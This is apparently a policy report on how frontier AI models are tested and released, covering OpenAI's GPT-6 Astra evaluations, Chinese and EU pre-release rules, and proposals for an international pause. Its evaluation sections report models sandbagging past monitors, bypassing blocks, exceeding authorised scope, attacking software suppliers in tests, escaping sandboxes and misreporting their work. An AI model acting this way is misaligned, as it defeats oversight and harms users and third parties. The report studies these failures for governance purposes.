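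Thompson's argument better explains why officials would want such a power. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If the jailbreak had given the public all of that ability, other models would not have offered an equivalent, and a programme to patch the country's hospitals and water systems would have come far too late. A government needs some way to act within hours in a case like that. The problem in June was that the government treated a disputed and possibly minor bypass as it would have treated the worst one.

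The two approaches are compatible, and the June order contains some of each. Apart from the review of models, it tells agencies to strengthen federal networks and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

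## Two release decisions made on test results: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

While the government's review framework stayed secret, OpenAI made two release decisions in September 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra despite concluding that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks, but it restricted the most dangerous functions to vetted users. By the end of the month it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had set. OpenAI published a long list of test results for the first model and apparently none for the second.

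### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
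- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when somebody gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did. Axios wrote that the delay in between might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were good enough. Both relied on an internal report, and OpenAI published only a summary because some details could help attackers.

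OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders, and planned to release it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). The general release refuses to write code that demonstrates an attack, and business customers get it only if an administrator switches it on, according to The Next Web (2026). In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such code under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms from the restrictions could stop legitimate work unrelated to security.

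### What each kind of test can show

OpenAI's evidence came from three kinds of test, which support different conclusions.

| Kind of test | What testers do | What a bad result establishes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Remove safeguards, supply tools and time, and set a dangerous task | The model can do it | Whether it would succeed with more time or better tools |
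| Safeguard | Attack the protections and try to get forbidden help | The protections can fail in that way | Whether somebody will find an attack that nobody tried |
| Behaviour | Set a task without asking for harm, and watch what the model does | The model sometimes misbehaves unprompted | Whether it behaves as well elsewhere, or when it sees no sign of a test |

One genuine success in a test is enough to show that a model has a capability. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools. They let it run up to 64 helper agents and offered no advice. After 29 hours it had an attack that worked on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Astra also broke the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

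Irregular, an outside security company, got a different result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. Someone who saw only these results might have concluded that Astra fell short of Critical. OpenAI's tests used different targets and conditions, and Astra's successes in them are enough to show that it reached Critical, even though it failed some of Irregular's tests.

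A success can still mislead if the answer was in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known browser flaws, but in one task it failed to use the flaw it had been given and used a different one from its training data instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better than Sol on that too.

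Low scores are even harder to interpret, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered. On a 60-question test of practical biology, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, Astra did so in ways that evaded monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance.

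Cheating creates similar uncertainty. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheated task as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since a model that cheats has not demonstrated the skill being tested but may still have it. Under a release rule based on time horizons, the scoring method could therefore determine whether the model is released.

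Safeguard tests have to account for attackers who try repeatedly. OpenAI collected cyber prompts designed to get past a model's training, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. This comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the prompts came from attackers built to defeat earlier models. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the commercial product adds filters that this test left out, so the true figure for customers should be much lower.

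Four private companies attacked Astra with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and then worked to block them. Its staff had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. As with Fable 5, a clean result is mainly evidence of what those particular testers could find.

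Stronger safeguards usually also block more legitimate work. In SecureBio's tests of biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Testers can measure both kinds of error, but they cannot calculate how many legitimate researchers it is acceptable to block in order to stop one attacker.

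Behaviour tests check for a different danger, that the model will do harm without being asked. In one of OpenAI's tests, an error message or a content rule blocked the model's task. Sol looked for a way round the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra had a clean record in the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, but this does not prove that it would always leave surrounding systems alone, and OpenAI added a warning to that effect six days after release.

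The most realistic of these tests replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Each model continued the work from the same point while another AI model simulated the software's responses and a monitor looked for misconduct. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged run, Astra was denied access to the normal way of adding test users, so it wrote them directly into the database without asking. Astra's rate was about 630 serious flags per million tasks, although OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently.

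### Models that recognise a test

A behaviour test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness caused models to behave better, so a test can make a model look safer than it is.

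Apollo had three days to examine Astra before release. In simulated research on the welfare of AI systems, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

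OpenAI can partly answer this, because Astra expressed awareness of a test only 9.6% of the time in the replayed coding tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

This helps, but researchers can count awareness only when the model writes it down, and Astra has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told models to shape their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It was also less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline in how much the reasoning reveals among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its better behaviour mattered more. But much of the evidence for better behaviour depends on reading that reasoning,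 so it is hard to assess the improvement separately from the decline.

### The UK institute's simulations

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on outside software suppliers, to solve simulated cyber challenges. The challenges were very hard to solve honestly, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested on a smaller set. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and no real system was within reach.

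OpenAI's system card gives different figures, from the institute's testing before release. Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute probably used a different mix of scenarios for the later figure. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal, but clearer instructions did not always help. In some tests, Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was off limits.

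These results seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, but both could be true. In OpenAI's test, a model could take a shortcut inside the test environment, whereas in the institute's scenarios it could take a long route through the outside world. Another difference is that the institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness, so a more capable model could score worse without being more inclined to attack. A regulator would want to know both the rate of attempts and the rate of successes.

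Evaluation awareness could instead mean that the test exaggerates the danger. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and it may have attacked only when it had correctly worked this out. But the institute pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then gone beyond their permitted scope. The institute was still running experiments on this when Astra went on sale.

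### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The UK institute (AISI) published its findings on 28 September. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to do longer, harder tasks with less human help. In internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

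Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. One improvement was that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between the two, which makes sense because a model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task will sometimes find an unauthorised one.

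None of these reports gives a score, a pass mark or the name of the person who made the final decision. OpenAI has a written threshold for Critical cyber capability, though applying it takes judgement. But it has not published a definition of the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have met it or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard next time.

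### What the tests achieved

Within a month, test results shaped the release of GPT-6 Astra and stopped that of GPT-6.1 Astra. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted the model's cyber functions, blocked newly discovered jailbreaks and extended its internal monitoring to customers. Its testers also reported the software flaws the model had found so that the software's makers could fix them.

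The second decision is stronger evidence that a developer will act on bad results from a behaviour test, because OpenAI gave up a planned product and not just a few functions. However, a model that ignores its users' limits and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back. The company was under heavy scrutiny that week, just after pausing work on its most capable models. A harder case would be a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people. The nearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released.

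### What a check at release leaves out

OpenAI's staff were using Astra before it went on sale. The company now requires a new model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and it restricts access at first. On paper, these rules cover much of the period before release. But no outside body has to approve the test results, and the testing requirement doesn't cover everything that happens during training. In the incident of 20 September, the monitors raised an alert 15 minutes after an agent got online, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, despite its 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

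Testing also carries risks. The 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in the UK institute's tests occurred during 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to the technical paper Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened an account on a software-sharing site and tried to win over the maintainer of a real project.

Products also change after release. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to its system card on "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra. A government that had examined Astra on 3 September would have approved it without seeing this use. OpenAI also plans to relax some cyber restrictions as it learns to identify legitimate defenders. That may well be sensible, but it means next year's safeguards will differ from the ones that testers attacked.

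Safeguard tests are much less useful for openly published models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, and can retrain it to stop refusing. A capability test with the safeguards removed is then the best guide to what the public can do with the model, but even that may be an underestimate, because users can add their own training and tools.

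Some harms depend mainly on where and how people use a model. OpenAI tested several models in simulated workplaces with email, sales software and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs. When OpenAI added written rules about when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the rules and 3.0% with them. Leaving out the rules would more than double a business's risk with Sol but hardly change it with Astra. These rates don't measure the risk of letting an agent edit a hospital's patient records.

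### Who may accept the risk

Even if all these tests were perfect and everyone agreed that Astra would do something seriously wrong in 630 of every million tasks, somebody would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. The answer would depend on how bad the incidents were, how useful the other tasks were and who suffered the harm. A customer who loses files has at least chosen to use Astra, unlike a hospital whose systems fail because an agent attacked its software supplier.

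OpenAI's leaders answered this question for Astra. They were well informed, but they accepted a risk on behalf of people who had no say in the decision and no share in the profits. Outsiders can hardly hold them to the phrase "sufficiently minimize", because it does not specify how much risk may remain.

Other fields have made that judgement publicly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, suggests that workers should ordinarily face a yearly risk of death of no more than about 1 in 1,000, and sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Nobody can yet estimate the danger from an AI model well enough to apply a limit like that. But a government could already decide who makes the final decision on a release, and whether people who never chose to use the model should be represented in it.

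## Compulsory checks before release in China and the European Union

Chinese and European Union law differ on who makes the final decision to release an AI model. In China, a company must complete a filing with the internet regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public. In the EU, the developer decides when to release a model, but the law requires it to test the most powerful ones, and since August 2026 officials have had the power to take a model off the market.

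### How a Chinese company gets permission

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase could describe almost any public chatbot, and lawyers treat the duty as general. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the provider files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and separately files the generative AI service through the regulator's provincial office.

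Article 17 does not state that the filing must come before launch. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts how officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its politics, which turned the register into a licensing system. Officials can also order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation, and they can have foreign services blocked.

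Filing is now routine in China. The register of generative AI services held 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 apps, running on models already filed, had gone through a simpler registration with local officials. These figures count services, not models or companies (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026). The regulator's notices list completed filings but not refusals, so they don't show how many services it has stopped.

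Figures on delays are scarce. In February 2026, Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is about twice the 30 days that the American order allows for voluntary review. Beijing handles more filings than any other city, so less experienced offices may take longer.

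### What the Chinese test looks for

The assessment follows a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, as did several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

For the test, the provider compiles one bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers, another of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers take random samples from each bank and mark the model's answers. They check the training data in a similar way.

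| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
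| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before any filtering, so fewer bad answers should reach users. But it is an average across all kinds of risk. If 50 of 2,000 questions covered one kind, a model could get all 50 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

The limit on refusals is sensible, because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything remotely sensitive. It also has a political effect, because a developer cannot avoid China's political system, history and heroic martyrs by making the model refuse all questions about them. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer have to cover these subjects.

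The standard divides the risks into 31 categories and sets a minimum number of questions for each. The total minimums for each group are as follows.

| Group | Categories | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
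| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial information |

The first two groups account for 850 of these 1,130 questions, or about 75%. Only three of the 31 categories are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. Much of the rest would be familiar to content moderators at American companies. However, the core-values group also includes "false and harmful information" and any other illegal content, and officials could stretch either category to cover a good deal of criticism. Providers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, including at least 200 for each category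 in the core-values group, and update it weekly.

No category covers skill at breaking into computers, help with making a biological weapon, deceiving testers or escaping from a sandbox. A question about pathogens might fit under national security or illegal content, but the standard does not require one. An examiner who marks single answers would also miss some of these dangers, such as a model spending more than a day building an attack on a browser, as GPT-6 Astra did.

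The standard does require some ordinary engineering. Providers must check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and audit the code they use for security flaws. They must also keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. This separation is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access, and it may be far from enough to contain an agent that is trying to escape.

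China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025 discusses larger dangers, such as loss of control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and sets no test that a company must pass.

In 2026, China mostly extended its rules to new kinds of product. Companies now file models that run on phones, and rules on services that imitate a human companion took effect in July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) lists security duties throughout such a service's life and a ban on giving users' conversations to third parties. According to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, the regulator also announced in July that the first stage of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information. The government's planning agency was speeding up work on a general AI law, which might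 eventually cover dangerous capabilities.

China's rules have probably given users better filters and more consistent refusals, and over a thousand services have gone through a common process that no American law requires. Officials have probably learned much less about whether a model could do serious damage. Article 2 also exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so the rules would not have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which a research model carried out during a test. Such an attack would still have broken other laws.

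The regime did far more to change who decides on a release. A company can no longer launch a public chatbot on its own judgement, and must explain its training data and algorithms when inspectors ask. But the Measures provide no way to appeal against a refusal, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. The regulator can question and punish companies, which meets part of Bovens's standard of answerability, but no independent forum can question or punish the regulator.

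### The European duty to test

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), the main duties in Article 55 are to assess and reduce the risks from developing these models, document safety tests and report serious incidents.

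Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Act also obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them and to monitor them once they are on the market (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Act itself requires adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must do it. The requirement for outside testing comes mainly from a code of practice that sets out how a company can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

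Signatories to the code must always consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Chinese test largely omits the first three.

A European provider, however, can release a model without waiting for permission, once it has run its tests and decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can step in if it disagrees. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. She writes that it can evaluate a model before release, but the Act does not generally make the developer wait for that evaluation.

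On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers "to get their house in order" and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could go beyond fines and withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

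### What the Commission has done so far

Up to early December 2026, the Commission's AI Office had used its new powers over these models only to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If TIC's en la Web's blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) is right, the requests went to more than 30 providers, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

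The summer's break-ins then took up much of the office's attention. Virkkunen called a meeting of the Act's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and on the panel's advice the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In early November it sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. It had their replies by 24 November.

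Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that a second round was necessary because the Commission still had no overall picture. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, she said, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This seriously weakens any duty to report, since a company cannot report a break-in it has not noticed.

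Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies for December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was studying the replies. The Commission had not found a breach or fined either company.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubt that it does, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official disagreed in remarks published by Punto Informatico, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could also count as a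 failure to assess risks during internal research.

On the official's reading, the Commission could punish a company after an escape but could not check its sandbox beforehand. The threat of punishment would still give the company a reason to build a better sandbox. If the Act instead covers risk assessment during research, a company could be in breach before anything escaped. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it refers to risks from development as well as from sale and use. OpenAI could still argue that the article did not apply to the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

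The Act has probably produced little new safety knowledge so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models and inviting outsiders to examine them. Incident reports could become more valuable if the AI Office pooled them and warned every developer when one of them found an escape route.

The EU's rules have shifted decisions away from developers less than China's have, but companies can contest the Commission's decisions more easily than those of Chinese regulators. The developer still decides first, based on its own tests. The Commission can then demand evidence and overrule the developer, which can challenge the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice. This comes close to Bovens's standard on paper, but the Commission has yet to enforce a decision about an AI model.

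### Control over what models may say

Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that requiring approval before release would give a government power over speech. A developer earns nothing from a new model until officials approve it, so officials can demand concessions. At first they might ask for proof that the model won't help people build cyberweapons, but a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep the voluntary testing that American companies already accept, and he cites China as a warning that a light requirement can grow.

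The Chinese case supports his point about procedure, since a register did turn into something like a licence. It is weaker evidence that safety checks turn into censorship, because content control was part of the plan from the start. The first rule in Article 4 of the 2023 Measures already required providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". China censored newspapers and websites, then extended the practice to chatbots. This does not show that a country which began by testing for cyberweapons would end up testing for political opinions. Refusing to pass a licensing law does not remove the danger either, because the US government shut down Fable 5 without one.

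Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that a well-written law would limit what officials could demand. Publishing the criteria is not enough. The Chinese standard is public and gives exact pass marks, but an official could find harm to the national image in almost any critical answer. A law could confine examiners to questions that leave much less room for opinion, such as whether a model can build a working attack on a browser. But even a short list of dangers can raise questions about speech. The European list includes harmful manipulation, and deciding whether a model is manipulative or just persuasive could involve judging what it tells people about politics.

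Courts can provide another limit. Since 2 December, the EU has banned companies from offering AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. Because legislators wrote the forbidden content into law, officials have less discretion than they would under a general power to approve models.

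But a lawsuit can take years, and a company with a finished model might prefer to make a political concession and release it next week. A deadline would help if the company could release the model once it passed, unless the regulator had refused in writing and given reasons. The European system puts less of this pressure on companies, because a provider that rejects an official's demand can release its model anyway and argue later. If the model is dangerous, the public would be exposed to it until the Commission acted.

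Independent reviewers could make political interference harder to hide. If they published their findings on what a model can do, an official who blocked a harmless model would have to explain why. The EU's scientific panel has part of this role. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risks (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), and the panel has already influenced what the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic. But it only advises, and reviewers would offer little protection if a government could dismiss them for an unwelcome result.

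## Proposals for an international halt

Chinese and European rules apply only to companies that want Chinese or European users, so a developer could train a dangerous model and keep it out of both markets. Some researchers therefore want governments to stop frontier development everywhere at once. Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian states as far as anyone can verify compliance, does not specify what the parties would agree to. Two other proposals are much more detailed. One would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, and the other would replace the chips.

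### A ceiling on training

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Its draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No control |
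| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer hands over its code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The draft's ceiling on training compute is low compared with what recent models have used. DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, count between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could do only limited further training on them. The researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody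 can reliably predict that before training it.

Governments could enforce the ceiling only if they knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, owners would have to move any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so somebody could cheat with a group that size but would need about two years to reach the ceiling. To prevent larger hidden clusters, countries would give 14 days' notice before moving chips and update their registers every 90 days.

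The United States and China would run the agreement through a council where each had a veto. Members would deny AI chips to countries that did not join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with sanctions and escalate to "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage.

Scher and colleagues believed their plan would work if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it might not if they waited. The plan controls training and mostly leaves the use of models alone, so it has to start before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Less than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cyberattacks. A treaty signed now would probably need some controls on use as well, even though Astra is not a superintelligence.

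### Why limits on hardware are not enough

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can make up for missing chips. Scher and colleagues describe several ways this could happen.

The first is gradual. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling about threefold a year, in five years a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes more than 2 × 10^26 today. The smallest cluster inspectors need to find would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the researchers think would be wrong even if it were possible.

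Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress would. A jump like that could undermine the treaty with little warning. Someone might also find an approach quite unlike current AI that needs far fewer chips.

The treaty would therefore ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. To detect violations, governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. If a developer proposed a medium-sized training run with an unfamiliar method, inspectors would have evidence that somebody had been doing banned research.

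One objection to allowing only approved training methods is that it would restrict scientific freedom and be very hard to check. A better method may take only a few pages to describe, and its inventor can test it on a handful of chips. Inspectors would catch only someone who used a new method in front of them. A ban on publishing such methods would also invite a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

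Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a long halt must limit both chips and research, because AI could still progress through better methods if only chips were limited. They want the research ban to be as narrow as possible, with exemptions for specialised applications, and point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

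The reply is convincing about why a ban is needed, at least for a halt meant to last decades, but less so about how compliance would be checked. A forbidden experiment on algorithms runs on the same computers as a permitted one, so it is harder to detect than nuclear weapons research, which eventually needs uranium or plutonium. A ban could still slow progress considerably without catching everyone. Companies now pay many researchers very well to improve their models and give them thousands of chips for experiments. A ban would end most of that openly funded work, even if a few people carried on in private.

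### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus.

One proposal depends on the difference between training a model and using it. Using a model, called inference, runs a calculation forwards to an answer and leaves the model's weights fixed. Training also runs a calculation backwards to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, and then changes the weights. Factories would switch from chips that do both well to inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. People could keep using existing models, but neither they nor an AI system could practically train a successor on the new chips.

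The strictest version builds a single model into the circuits. *Hardwired*, an article on the Toronto startup Taalas, describes an existing chip of this kind, the company's HC1, which has the weights of a small Meta language model permanently etched into it. Taalas claims that it produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but no independent tester had published results when the article appeared. Even the etched model is not completely fixed, because the HC1 also has some rewritable memory that accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter how a model behaves. Somebody would have to train an adapter on other hardware.

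A less strict version would allow any model that regulators had approved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a separate proposal, describes how a chip could check for permission. The authority signs a licence with a secret key, and the chip verifies the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. Each licence must match a new random number that the chip generates, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Designers might adapt this check so that the chip runs only approved models.

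### Where governments would enforce it

Chip design is a poor place to enforce a pause because many companies do it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei as designers of AI chips, besides the market leader, Nvidia. Far fewer companies supply the equipment for making the chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. One of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. High-purity quartz and refined rare earths also come from only a few places.

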